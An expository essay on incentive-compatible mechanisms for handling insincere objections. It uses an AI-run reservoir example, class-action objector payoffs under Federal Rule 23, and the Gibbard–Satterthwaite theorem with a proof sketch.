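# Incentive-compatible mechanisms that make insincere objections unprofitable

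## Objections, unanimity and the case for not judging sincerity

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for group decisions when members have private information that the decision depends on and may have reason to misreport it. A rule is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by misreporting. Economists usually apply the idea to auctions and public works, but it also applies to objections. Many institutions, and some proposals for governing artificial intelligence, let a person who would suffer from an action stop it by objecting. Any such right gives people a reason to object falsely, for instance to collect a payment for giving way. One response is to try to find out who is sincere. Another is to arrange payments so that nobody gains from a false objection, which removes the need to judge sincerity.

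Suppose an AI steward runs a reservoir shared by four people. It proposes a new schedule for releasing water, which it may adopt only if none of the four objects. If anyone does, the old schedule, called the *status quo*, continues. A person's *value* for the new schedule is the most they would pay to have it or, if it hurts them, the least they would accept to bear it, written as a negative number. Everyone's value for the status quo is zero by convention. Ana's value for the new schedule is +50, Ben's +30, Chloe's +20 and Dev's −60. The gains total 100 and the loss is 60, so the four together would be 40 better off. Dev can still block the schedule by objecting, and so can any of the others.

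### What a veto protects and what it costs

A unanimity rule is attractive because the steward cannot make anyone worse off over their protest. It also spares the steward from comparing one person's gains with another's losses, a comparison many people distrust. Calling the schedule an improvement of 40 requires adding Ana's 50 to Dev's −60 as though a unit of money meant the same to both.

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, states the principle in its strictest form: no commitment should bind a person who did not authorize it, with each person's standing weighted by their stake. Farzulla writes this as the limiting case of a threshold rule, under which a decision has authority if the people who consent hold at least a fraction θ of the total stake. If each person's stake is the size of their value, Ana, Ben and Chloe hold 100 of the total 160, or 62.5%. The steward could then override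 Dev under a simple majority threshold but not under a two-thirds threshold. At θ = 1, everyone with any stake has a veto. Farzulla considers any lower threshold a relaxation of the principle rather than a version of it.

Other proposals for AI also give extra protection against unwanted outcomes, but less than a veto does. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster, and that it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, but the scheme weighs the strength of opposing wishes, so a lone dissenter has no guaranteed veto. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive ways to align an AI that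 maximize total welfare within limits, such as a cap on the harm to any individual. The reservoir schedule would be allowed under a cap of 70 but not under a cap of 50. The veto amounts to a cap of zero, with each person judging their own harm.

It also matters what happens if people fail to agree. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad (2023) holds that plans for transformative AI should come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", changes that leave nobody worse off. The proposed method is a bargain in which a person drawn at random decides if the parties fail to agree. A reply to the post objects that a few fanatics who want everyone else punished could then extort terrible concessions, because the others would fear a fanatic being drawn. Under a unanimity rule the fallback is the status quo, so nobody can threaten the others with anything worse than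 what they already have. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a discussion of a later variant of Yudkowsky's scheme, contains a narrower consent rule aimed at the same danger, under which the AI should heed a preference about a person, Steve, only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of its use.

All of this assumes that the steward knows whom to ask. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts every affected party as a stakeholder in an AI system, which will often mean the general public. For AI agents that act on a user's behalf, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who never dealt with the agent. The reservoir example simplifies the problem considerably by having four users and no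 bystanders.

A veto can cause deadlock. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a group should consent to. It argues that minorities should have blocking power, since a slim majority can otherwise approve things that badly harm a cohesive minority. It also cites the economist Hervé Moulin's proof that, if at least one option is always to survive, a group's power to strike out options cannot exceed its share of the population. Within that limit, one person in four may strike out at most a quarter of the options, whereas the steward's rule lets that person strike out every option except the status quo.

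*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) reports a small experiment in which six AI reviewers, three built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six technical designs that all counted as meeting the basic requirements. None of the designs passed when any reviewer could veto, but all six passed when the experimenters averaged the reviewers' scores instead. It was a single run, and the objectors had no money at stake. The reviewers deadlocked because they judged the designs by different priorities, even though none had a motive to lie.

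### Sincere, feigned and exaggerated objections

Dev objects sincerely if he reports his true loss of 60. If he reports 90, hoping the others will pay him that much to withdraw, his objection is *exaggerated* because he overstates a real loss. Chloe would gain 20, so any claim from her that the schedule harms her is *feigned*. Her veto is as effective as Dev's, and she may try to sell it. Feigned and exaggerated objections are both *insincere*, meaning that they misstate the objector's value. A person who withholds a needed consent to get a better deal is a *holdout*. Holdouts need not lie (Chloe could admit that she likes the schedule and still refuse to sign until someone pays her), but a false objection helps them hide their motive.

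Sincerity here means reporting the size of a loss accurately, whatever the motive for objecting. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say that they oppose all suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff mostly wants other people to be morally pure, and would want them punished if they kept eating meat even when fully informed. Because Todd can never prove that he is not like Jeff, the paper recommends treating everyone as a Todd in ordinary debate, but allowing for Jeffs when designing a powerful AI. An objector with Jeff's motives might still report his loss accurately. The steward therefore needs accurate reports rather than knowledge of motives, though these reports are still hard to get.

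### Why not simply judge who is sincere?

The steward can measure the water at Dev's intake and estimate his lost crops, but the least Dev would accept also depends on his plans, his debts and how much he likes the place as it is. If Dev claims a loss of 60, he can use the same words and show the steward the same dry field whether he would really lose 60 or only 40.

A sufficiently capable AI might be better at detecting insincerity. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that looks into the mind of a man called Fred, who says he must kill Steve because Steve hurts people, and finds that Fred simply hates Steve and has made up the reason. Among humans, however, Yudkowsky would treat Fred's disagreement as final if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate each other's wishes badly and are too ready to meddle for someone's "own good". He thinks that different precautions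 apply to machines. Even so, a steward that could read values well enough to grade objections would have little use for them, and the people at the reservoir would depend entirely on its reading. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) moves partly in this direction with a prompt that instructs a language model to simulate the bargain all the stakeholders would reach if they were present, even where the story says they are not. Simulating the bargain rules out feigned objections, but it also leaves the real Dev unable to object.

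Judging sincerity can silence honest objectors. Suppose the steward's test for insincerity is right nine times in ten and one objection in ten is insincere. Out of 100 objections, the test catches 9 of the 10 insincere ones and wrongly condemns 9 of the 90 honest ones, so half of the people it silences are honest. If Dev is one of those honest objectors, the schedule goes ahead and he loses 60 with nothing in return, which the veto was meant to prevent. He also has no obvious way to appeal, since only he knows whether he was sincere.

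Judging sincerity also gives the judge the power to exclude people. Farzulla warns that whoever assigns the stakes can turn an error about who is affected into an error about who has authorized the decision, because a person with a stake of zero isn't counted. A steward that disbelieves Dev has, in effect, set his stake to zero. If the steward or its operator favors the steward's own schedule, the steward could dismiss any inconvenient objection by finding it insincere.

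### Judging the objection instead of the objector

Some institutions test the content of an objection instead of judging whether the objector is sincere. In Holacracy, a method for running organizations through defined roles, a facilitator treats each objection as an argument and so "doesn't need to psychoanalyze" anyone. "I don't like this" fails because it identifies no harm. A claim of very slight inconvenience meets that requirement but may fail other tests.

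The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a more developed practice. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that requiring full consensus would let one stubborn person halt the work. The chair of a working group therefore decides whether the group has truly considered and answered each technical objection. A single unanswered objection can hold up a proposal that a hundred people support, but once it has been answered, it can't block the proposal, however many people repeat it. In Resnick's hardest case, a member who has lost an argument recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who had never taken part, to post the same complaint. The chair asks each of them for new information, gets none, and may declare rough consensus. Resnick also doesn't count it as agreement when two members drop their objections to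 each other's proposals as a trade, because the group then has two unaddressed problems. Under that rule, objectors have little to gain by offering to withdraw an objection, since the group must still address the issue.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested a revised rule with their AI reviewers. An objection counted only if it named a concrete, checkable flaw, and it stood until the reviewer withdrew it or acknowledged a rebuttal. Two of the six designs passed, and three passed after the reviewers adjusted the rule's settings. The rule had four other parts, including a filter for designs that were worse on every score, so the run cannot isolate the effect of requiring checkable objections. The experiment also did not test whether the rule would withstand reviewers trying to game it.

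At the reservoir, a content test would help with some feigned objections. If Chloe claims that the schedule will leave her intake dry in August, the steward can check. The test would do little about exaggeration, because a claimed loss of 90 and a claimed loss of 60 rest on the same checkable facts. It would also favor articulate people, because a facilitator who goes only by the stated argument must pass over a real loss that someone cannot put into words. Someone still has to rule on what counts as answering an objection. Resnick acknowledges that rough consensus relies heavily on the chair's good judgment, with appeals as the safeguard.

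### Mechanisms and the properties they need

The alternative is to change what a false report gets Dev, without judging whether he is truthful. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision and a set of payments. In a simple mechanism without payments, each person reports a value, and the steward adopts the schedule if the reports add up to more than zero. Honest reports add up to 40, so the steward adopts the schedule.

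To say who gains from what, the theory needs a measure of welfare, and the usual one is *quasi-linear utility*, the assumption that a person's welfare is their value for the outcome plus the money they receive. If the steward adopts the schedule and Dev receives 70, his welfare is −60 + 70 = 10. In symbols, write $x = 1$ if the steward adopts the schedule and $x = 0$ if not, $v_i$ for person $i$'s true value and $t_i$ for the money they receive, which is negative if they pay. Then welfare is

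$$u_i = v_i x + t_i .$$

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no one can ever do better than by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. The simple adding-up rule is not strategy-proof, because when the others report their gains of 100, Dev can report −101, block the schedule and end at 0 instead of −60. *Bayesian incentive compatibility* is a weaker property, which requires only that truthful reporting be best on average for a person who has correct beliefs about the others and expects them to be truthful. Under such a mechanism, exaggerating his loss might sometimes win Dev extra money, but it would lose him at least as much on average by blocking schedules that would have left him ahead. This could stop being true if he learned the others' exact figures.

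The payments must also meet two further requirements. *Voluntary participation* means that no one ends up worse off than under the status quo, so Dev must receive at least 60 if the schedule goes ahead. *Budget balance* means that total payments made equal total payments received. If Ana pays 30, Ben 18 and Chloe 12, and Dev receives the 60, both requirements are met, and their final welfare levels are 20, 12, 8 and 0 respectively. These payments are based on everyone's true values, but the steward has only the values they report.

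Economists have devised several payment rules that bear on this difficulty, among them the pivotal tax, which charges a person whose report changes the decision for the net loss this causes the others, and schemes that compensate people for the losses they report. The case for relying on such rules in place of verdicts on sincerity has four premises:

1. People object insincerely only for gain. Chloe feigns a loss because she expects to profit from it.
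2. A payment rule can remove the gain, so that neither Chloe's feigned loss nor Dev's extra 30 ever leaves them better off than the truth would.
3. Such a rule needs no verdict on anyone's sincerity. The steward computes the decision and the payments from the reports alone.
4. Honest objections keep their force under it. Dev's true loss of 60 protects him as well as his veto did.

If all four hold, the steward can take every objection at face value and still give nobody a reason to invent one.

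## When a false objection pays

Under the steward's original rule, with one proposal, one vote and no money, nobody at the reservoir gains by lying. Chloe would gain 20 from the new schedule. If someone else objects, the schedule fails whatever she does. If nobody else objects, she loses the 20 by objecting. A false objection can therefore hurt her but never help her. Dev would lose 60 under the new schedule. If someone else objects, his vote changes nothing, and if nobody else does, objecting saves him the 60. Each does best by voting truthfully whatever the others do, so the rule is strategy-proof. Voters also can't exaggerate their losses, because a vote to object doesn't include an amount.

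The same reasoning covers every quota rule, under which a proposal passes once a fixed number of people support it. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes this family of rules, which includes unanimity as the case where the quota is everyone. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) contains a similar proof for rules that go through a series of groups and let the first unanimous group decide. These arguments depend on there being only two options. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out nearly every voting rule of this kind.

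Under honest voting, Dev still vetoes, so the four lose the 40 they could have gained together. *Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023) examines what payments could add. It considers rules that are strategy-proof, leave nobody worse off than the status quo and never pay out more than they collect. It excludes any rule that another strategy-proof, deficit-free rule improves on for some people without hurting anyone. In the remaining rules, the designer fixes a price for each person in advance, with the prices summing to zero, and the reform goes ahead only if everyone accepts it at their own price. Plain unanimity sets every price at zero, and it is the only one of these rules that treats everyone alike. The balanced payments in the earlier example, under which Dev receives 60, would work as such prices and get the schedule through. But the steward has to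 choose the numbers without using anyone's report. Dev would honestly refuse an offer of 59, but if the steward raised offers in response to his objections, he would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Where the gain comes from

A feigned objection leaves the objector worse off whenever it decides the vote, so the objector must expect to make up the loss elsewhere, most obviously through a *payment for withdrawing*. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have agreed to pay Dev his 60, with Chloe contributing 12, which leaves her 8 ahead. She now claims that the schedule harms her too, refuses to contribute and asks for 10. Ana and Ben gain 80 between them, so they can pay Dev and Chloe and still keep 10. Chloe ends up with 30 instead of 8. She is bluffing, since a veto would leave her with nothing, but the others can't tell. A payment rule can deal with this by making what Chloe receives independent of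 what she claims, but only if no money changes hands outside the rule, such as in a private payment after the meeting.

Chloe might also hold out for a *better later proposal*. If she expects the steward to respond to a veto with a schedule worth 35 to her, she will turn down the one worth 20. The argument for honest voting fails here because the alternative to the schedule is no longer the status quo. A payment rule could help if people reported together their values for every schedule the steward might propose. A rule that handles one proposal at a time can't help unless the steward can convince everyone that it won't make another proposal after a veto.

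*Delay* can benefit even someone who likes the proposal. Ben has planted for the old schedule and would prefer the new one to start after the harvest. The steward can account for this in the payment rule by treating the starting date as part of the decision, so that Ben pays for the months the others lose. An objector can also use delay as leverage, because people will pay to end it.

In a *trade on another decision*, Ben objects to a schedule he likes until Ana drops her opposition to his new pump. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) restates an older result that voting on each item with its own quota is strategy-proof if preferences are separable, meaning that a person's view of one item doesn't depend on the outcome of the others. That result covers only people acting alone, and Ben and Ana are making a deal. A payment rule that covers only the schedule can't control the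 pump decision, and one that covers both must still work when the two coordinate.

Some objectors want to change what others believe about them. Chloe might give up 20 today to earn a *reputation for toughness*, so that people offer her more next time. Or her veto might *signal her private information*. Suppose she and Ana are in court over an old water right. Chloe suggests that she expects to win by refusing a deal that looks good for her, and Ana may then settle on terms better for Chloe. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (Balzer and Schneider, 2022) studies vetoes of this kind, such as those by litigants who refuse arbitration and firms that start a standards war instead of agreeing on a standard. In its model, the status quo is a further contest, and what each party gets from it depends on what the others believe.

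Balzer and Schneider's remedy uses information instead of money. A payment rule could offset Chloe's gain only if the steward knew what the impression was worth to her in court. Under their remedy, each party gives private information to a device, such as a lawyer with sealed instructions, before the vote. The device publishes a blurred version only if someone vetoes. The others can't commit to ignoring what it publishes, so the vetoer no longer controls what they conclude. Balzer and Schneider prove that, with such a device and a sufficiently flexible set of possible agreements, the designer loses nothing by proposing an agreement that everybody accepts. The device then never has to publish anything.

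Finally, a user may object for a *reward from an outsider*. A bottling company downstream pays Chloe 25 to block the schedule, which leaves her 5 better off. Charging her for a decisive objection would raise the bribe the company has to pay, but a company with enough at stake would pay it. No rule that applies only to the four users can prevent this.

### Paid to go away: objectors in class actions

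American courts have dealt with the first of these motives for decades. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, and a settlement binds every member who has not opted out. A judge must approve the settlement as fair, and any member may object and then appeal if the judge overrules the objection. This right matters because by this stage the plaintiffs' lawyers and the defendant both want the settlement approved, so objectors are often the only people arguing against it.

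Even a frivolous appeal can also delay the members' money, the lawyers' fees and the end of the case for the defendant, as Fitzpatrick (2020) explains in *Objector Blackmail Update*. Paying the objector to drop the appeal may then be cheaper than winning. Lawyers who made a practice of objecting for such payments became known as "professional objectors". In comments on a proposed reform, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI, 2017), a think tank, argued that an objector had a better chance of being paid to withdraw than of winning, so the system rewarded bad-faith objections more reliably than good ones.

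In *Pearson v. Target Corp*, Judge Hamilton (2020) describes a $7.5 million settlement over dietary supplements to which three class members filed objections of about four pages each. Randy Nunez said that only his own lawyers had authority to settle part of the case. Steven Buckley said that the class's lawyers were taking 33% of the fund when they deserved no more than 20%, a difference of $975,000. Patrick Sweeney complained, among other things, that the defendants had not admitted breaking a telephone law that nobody had accused them of breaking. All three appealed the settlement's approval, then dropped their appeals before filing a brief. Another class member, Theodore Frank, suspected a payoff and eventually forced disclosure. Nunez and Buckley had received $60,000 each and Sweeney $10,000, while the class got nothing from the deals.

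The trial court found no proof of blackmail and let the three objectors keep the money. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that they had sold something they didn't own, whether or not their objections had merit. They had sold either the whole class's chance of a better settlement or, if the objections had no merit, only their power to obstruct everyone else's case. Hamilton added that their conduct showed they had never taken the objections seriously, but the order to give up the money did not depend on that. Nunez tried to present his $60,000 as the price of a separate lawsuit he had brought in California, which would have made it payment for a different decision. The court answered that the settlement had already made that lawsuit worthless.

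### What the 2018 rule changed

A 2003 amendment to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23, which governs class actions, required a judge's permission to withdraw an objection but not to drop an appeal. Fitzpatrick recounts that objectors therefore waited for the appeal. Since December 2018, Rule 23(e)(5)(B) has barred any payment for forgoing or withdrawing an objection or appeal unless the trial court approves it after a hearing. A companion provision requires objectors to state their grounds specifically and to say whether they speak for themselves, part of the class or all of it. *What Is a Fair Price for Objector Blackmail?* (Cabraser and Steinman, 2020) quotes the committee's explanation that a payment may serve the class in one case but encourage improper objections in later ones.

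Fitzpatrick had asked for a simpler rule, a flat ban on paying objectors to drop appeals. It would deter people who wanted only money but not those who wanted a better settlement, and no judge would have to tell them apart. Courts could still reward objectors who improved a settlement, under a separate provision. The idea resembles mechanism design, but it wouldn't suit the reservoir. In a class action, a good objection usually benefits many members, so little is lost if the objector can't be paid to drop it. Dev's loss of 60 is his alone, and a ban on paying him would leave the steward no way to overcome Dev's honest veto.

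There is little evidence on the adopted rule. Fitzpatrick found six rulings on proposed payments up to April 2020. Four approved the payment and two refused it. Two of the approving courts cited the delay that the class would avoid, but Fitzpatrick likens paying for that reason to paying a bank robber to return the money. The approval he finds easiest to defend gave $1,906,000 to twelve objectors who had suggested a lottery to get more class members to file claims. In the three approved cases with published amounts, the payments tracked the hours of the objectors' lawyers more than the size of the fees at stake, so objecting may have become less lucrative.

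Insincere objections had not obviously become rarer by 2019. Fitzpatrick counted appeals in 107 of 2,809 settled class actions in 2018 and in 120 of 2,691 in 2019, a rise from 3.8% to 4.5%. These figures include appeals by anyone. His earlier research had found only 27 objector appeals in a year, so even a large fall in those might not show in the total. One year is also a short time for lawyers to learn what judges will tolerate.

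Cabraser and Steinman are more hopeful, largely because of one of the refusals. An objector had appealed, arguing that the class's lawyers were being paid too much, then offered to drop the appeal if his own lawyers received $300,000 of that money. Judge Lorna Schofield refused, the appeal went ahead, and the higher court rejected it two and a half weeks after hearing argument.

The rule does not reduce objectors' power to delay a settlement. According to *SiriusXM Settlement Payment Date* (Levine, 2026), a single appeal was holding up payment on 427,627 claims in a $28 million settlement with the radio company SiriusXM in October 2026, although nothing suggests that this objector is insincere. Some settlements instead try to make delay worthless by paying people early, since an objector gains little by threatening to hold up money that has already been paid. Fitzpatrick's earlier article,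 *The End of Objector Blackmail?* (2009), describes "quick-pay" terms that let the class's lawyers collect their fees before the appeals end. Cabraser and Steinman describe other terms that pay class members early. In the Volkswagen diesel case, about 90% of class members had their money by the time the appeals court ruled.

The 2018 rule also relies on a judge's discretion, which a payment rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Under guidelines from Duke Law School, courts should ask what the objection was worth to the class. That is a better question than whether the objector was sincere, but a judge still has to answer it, and judges sometimes consider sincerity too. In a case over stolen T-Mobile customer data, a trial judge threw out Cassie Hampe's objection to $78.75 million in lawyers' fees as a bad-faith attempt to extract money. JD Supra reports that a federal court had barred the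 head of her lawyers' firm from objecting to any class settlement unless he disclosed payments and a court approved them. The Eighth Circuit reversed the decision in *In re T-Mobile Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2024), calling it "ad hominem". It found no evidence that Hampe or her lawyers were seeking a payoff in this case, and it agreed with her about the fees.

### Do people object insincerely only for gain?

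The first premise of the case for payment rules was that people object insincerely only for gain. *Pearson* fits this well, since three objectors with little interest in their own arguments withdrew as soon as someone paid them. But the premise is useful only if "gain" means something the rule can take away. Chloe's bribe from the bottling company and her advantage in court are both gains, and the steward's payments affect neither. If "gain" covers everything a person might want, including the pleasure of spiting a neighbor, the premise becomes true almost by definition, but it no longer supports the second premise, that a payment rule can remove the gain.

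An outside interest does not show that an objection is false. Law360's *Objectors Sink $148M Lincoln National Class Deal At 2nd Circ* reports that objectors persuaded an appeals court to undo a $147.5 million insurance settlement. They were pursuing parallel cases of their own in other states, which gave them an obvious reason to want the settlement undone.

A narrower premise still holds. Someone who understands the rule and cares only about this decision and its payments will not object falsely once the payments are right. To rely on this, the steward would need some assurance that nobody at the reservoir has a pending lawsuit, has a second proposal in mind, or is being paid by someone downstream. It can ask about those things without knowing what anyone is thinking, but it would be investigating the objectors again.

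## Why voting rules without payments can be manipulated: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When the steward has a single proposal and no money changes hands, nobody at the reservoir gains by objecting falsely, but with two proposals someone can. Suppose the steward proposes plan A to the four users and adopts it if nobody objects. If someone objects, the steward proposes plan B, and if someone objects to B as well, the status quo continues. Ben ranks B first, A second and the status quo last. The others, including Dev this time, would accept either plan. If Ben is honest, he accepts A and the steward adopts it. If he claims that A would harm him, the steward proposes B, nobody objects, and Ben gets his favorite.

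If Ana prefers A to B, Ben's feigned objection hurts her, and she can't gain by objecting to B in return, because with A gone that would leave her with the status quo, which she likes least. Proposing B first doesn't help, because Ana would then have the same reason to object falsely to B. If the steward asked for objections to both plans at once, Ben might object to A and Ana to B, leaving both with their last choice.

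The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no acceptable voting rule can entirely prevent manipulation when there are three or more possible outcomes.

### What the theorem states

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite discovered the theorem independently. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, Satterthwaite proved it in his doctoral thesis but could not publish it in that form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article. Gibbard's article appeared in 1973. Satterthwaite's appeared in 1975 and connected the result to Arrow's theorem, an earlier impossibility result about combining individual rankings into a group ranking.

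Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement. Take any rule that uses people's rankings, and no element of chance, to select one option. Either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or the rule has a dictator, or it has at most two possible outcomes. A strategy-proof rule without a dictator must therefore break one of these conditions:

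- At least three outcomes are attainable, meaning that for each of them some combination of reports produces it. A ballot could list ten plans, but if only two of them can ever win, the theorem doesn't apply.
- People may hold and report any ranking of the options.
- The rule is deterministic, so the same reports always lead to the same single outcome. A rule that can end in a tie is incomplete until someone specifies how to break the tie.

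A dictator is a person who gets their favorite attainable outcome no matter what the others report. Dev's veto lets him force the status quo but not A or B, so he isn't a dictator. The steward's rule meets all three conditions and has no dictator, so it had to be open to a lie like Ben's.

More elaborate procedures fail too. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a broader theorem about *game forms*, which specify each player's possible moves and the resulting outcomes, but not the players' preferences. Only trivial game forms guarantee that every player, whatever their preferences, has a move that is best regardless of what the others do. The theorem covers systems in which voters grade the options instead of ranking them (Electowiki, *Gibbard's theorem*), as well as objections that people raise over several rounds.

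### A proof for two voters

The proof below draws on Demuynck's *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) and on a shortcut in Nisarg Shah's lecture slides. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only voters, A, B and the status quo S can each be the outcome, and the rule is strategy-proof. Then either Ana or Ben must be a dictator.

1. Suppose the rule picks A, and Ben then changes his report without moving anything from below A to above it. The rule must still pick A. If it switched to B, there would be two possibilities. Either his old ranking put B above A, and someone with that ranking would gain by submitting the new one, or both rankings put A above B, and someone with the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. The same holds for Ana and for any other options.
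2. If both voters rank A first, the rule picks A. Some pair of reports produces A, because A is attainable. Moving A to the top of both reports can't change that, by step 1, and neither can rearranging the options below it.
3. If both voters rank A above B, the rule doesn't pick B. Suppose it did. Moving A to the top of both rankings lifts nothing new above B, so B would still win by step 1. But step 2 requires A to win.
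4. Let Ana report A > B > S and Ben report B > A > S. Step 3 excludes S, so the rule picks A or B. Suppose it picks A (if it picks B, exchange the two voters' roles). Now let Ben report B > S > A, which is the lie he told the steward. S still can't win, because both voters rank B above it. B can't win, because the lie would then have paid. So A wins even though Ben ranks it last. By step 1, A then wins whenever Ana ranks it first, whatever Ben reports. Call this *controlling* A.
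5. The same argument works for any two options X and Y, and shows that either Ana controls X or Ben controls Y. Since Ana controls A, Ben can't control B or S. If he did, he and Ana could each rank an option they controlled first, and both options would have to win. Taking X = B and Y = S, it follows that Ana controls B. Taking X = S and Y = B, it follows that she controls S. Ana always gets her first choice.

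Step 5 fails with only two options. If the choice is between A and S, Ana and Ben can both control S, as they do when each holds an ordinary veto on a single proposal. This creates no conflict because they never need two different options to win.

Demuynck extends the result to larger groups by induction. If two voters always submit the same ranking, the rule in effect has one voter fewer. It remains strategy-proof, so it has a dictator. A dictator outside the pair also dictates under the original rule. If the pair is the dictator, the two-voter proof shows that one of them dictates when they vote separately and everyone else's reports are fixed. The same one must dictate whatever the others report. Otherwise, some outsider could change which of them dictates by changing their own report, and would gain from misreporting when the two wanted different things.

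### How often a lie would pay

The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists in at least one situation, which might be very rare. Under the steward's rule, if each of the four users is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, someone can gain by lying in 15 cases out of 1,296, or about 1.2%. In these cases, all four users rank the status quo last and at least one prefers B to A. However, such cases become more common as the steward's proposals improve. A well-meaning steward would try to propose only plans that everybody prefers to the status quo. If it succeeds, and each user is equally likely to favor either plan, someone can gain by lying in 15 cases out of 16.

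General results on frequency give weak guarantees. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, considered rules that treat at least four options alike, and proved that a random set of rankings allows a profitable lie with probability at least

$$10^{-4}\,\epsilon^2\, n^{-3} q^{-30},$$

where $n$ is the number of voters, $q$ the number of options and $\epsilon$ the rule's distance from the nearest dictatorship. With four voters and four options, this is less than one in $10^{23}$. It is useless as an estimate, but it shows that the probability can't shrink exponentially as voters or options are added. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) contains a related result for three options, under which even a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship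 or to having only two outcomes.

In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh review a different defense, choosing a rule so complicated that voters can't work out how to exploit it. For some rules, finding a successful lie is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases. Walsh found that an existing algorithm could often quickly find a way to manipulate one such rule, the single transferable vote, even with hundreds of candidates. The defense doesn't work at the reservoir, because a user ranking three options has only six ballots to try.

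If Ben blocks A and Chloe then turns out to dislike B, he is left with the status quo, his worst outcome, so he will lie only if he is fairly confident about how the others will vote. This need for information also makes manipulation unfair, because it favors people who know how their neighbors will vote. Conitzer and Walsh add that manipulation wastes effort and hides how popular the losing options were.

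### Restricting what people can want

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, so one way around it is to find decisions where their rankings are more limited. Suppose the only question is how much extra water to release each day, from 0 (the status quo) to 100. Each user has a favorite amount and, of any two amounts on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

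Moulin proved in 1980 which rules then work, and *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) restates his theorem. A rule that is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and allows any amount to win must take the $n$ reported favorites, add $n-1$ numbers fixed in advance, and choose the median of them all. Suppose Ana's favorite is 50, Ben's 40, Chloe's 30 and Dev's 0, and the fixed numbers are 0, 0 and 100. The median of the seven numbers is 30. Ben would like more, but reporting 90 instead of 40 leaves the median at 30, and reporting less than 30 lowers it. If all three fixed numbers are 0, the median is the smallest of the four favorites. Each person then has a veto, as if the steward raised the release until the first person objected.

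Ben's trick fails here because, if A is a small increase and B a larger one, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks B first, the status quo second and A last. But the steward can't make people's preferences single-peaked by rejecting such rankings. As Conitzer and Walsh note, that would only force people who really hold them to misreport. Someone at the reservoir might well want either a large release or none, because a small one would wet the fields without filling the canals.

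Real schedules also differ in timing, duration and who gets the water first. Similar rules can handle several questions separately and remain strategy-proof if people's preferences are of a suitable kind, but the combined result may please nobody. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, three people elect any number of three candidates, and a candidate needs two votes to win. Each voter wants a different pair elected but would rather have nobody than all three. Each candidate gets two votes, so all three win, even though every voter would have preferred to elect nobody.

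### Deciding partly by lot

In 1977, Gibbard examined whether adding chance to voting rules could help. Such a rule uses people's rankings to assign each option a probability of winning. It is strategy-proof if no one can ever raise their expected welfare by misreporting their ranking, however strongly they feel about the options. One strategy-proof rule picks a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another picks two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard called both unattractive, then proved that every strategy-proof rule is much like them, because it must be a lottery over rules in which only one person's ballot counts and rules in which only two options can win.

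If the outcome were decided by drawing one ballot at random, users would lose their veto. In the original example, one schedule is worth −60 to Dev, but the other three users' ballots all favor it, so he would have a three-in-four chance of losing 60.

A lottery over pairs can keep the veto. The steward could toss a coin between A and B and put only the winner to the four users, with the status quo as the fallback. Ben then has no reason to object to A, because blocking it no longer brings him B. The steward would have to refrain from proposing the other plan after a veto, even if everyone wanted it to. The coin might also pick A when all four prefer B. Gibbard shows that with three or more options, a strategy-proof lottery that avoids this kind of waste, never picking an option everyone ranks below another, must be a lottery over dictators.

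### Why payments escape the theorem, and how far

Payments work by restricting preferences in a usually plausible way. Once money can change hands, an outcome is a plan plus an amount paid to or by each person. If people could rank these outcomes in any way, some would prefer to lose money, and the theorem would apply again. Quasi-linear utility rules out such preferences. Given the same plan, Ben always prefers to have more money, and the steward knows this without asking him.

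Suppose plan A is worth 40 to Ana and 10 to Ben, plan B is worth 15 to Ana and 30 to Ben, and Chloe and Dev value each plan at 5. The totals are 60 for A and 55 for B. If Ben's false objection switches the plan from A to B, he gains 20 and Ana loses 25. If the steward charged him 25 for the switch, he would end up 5 worse off than if he had been honest.

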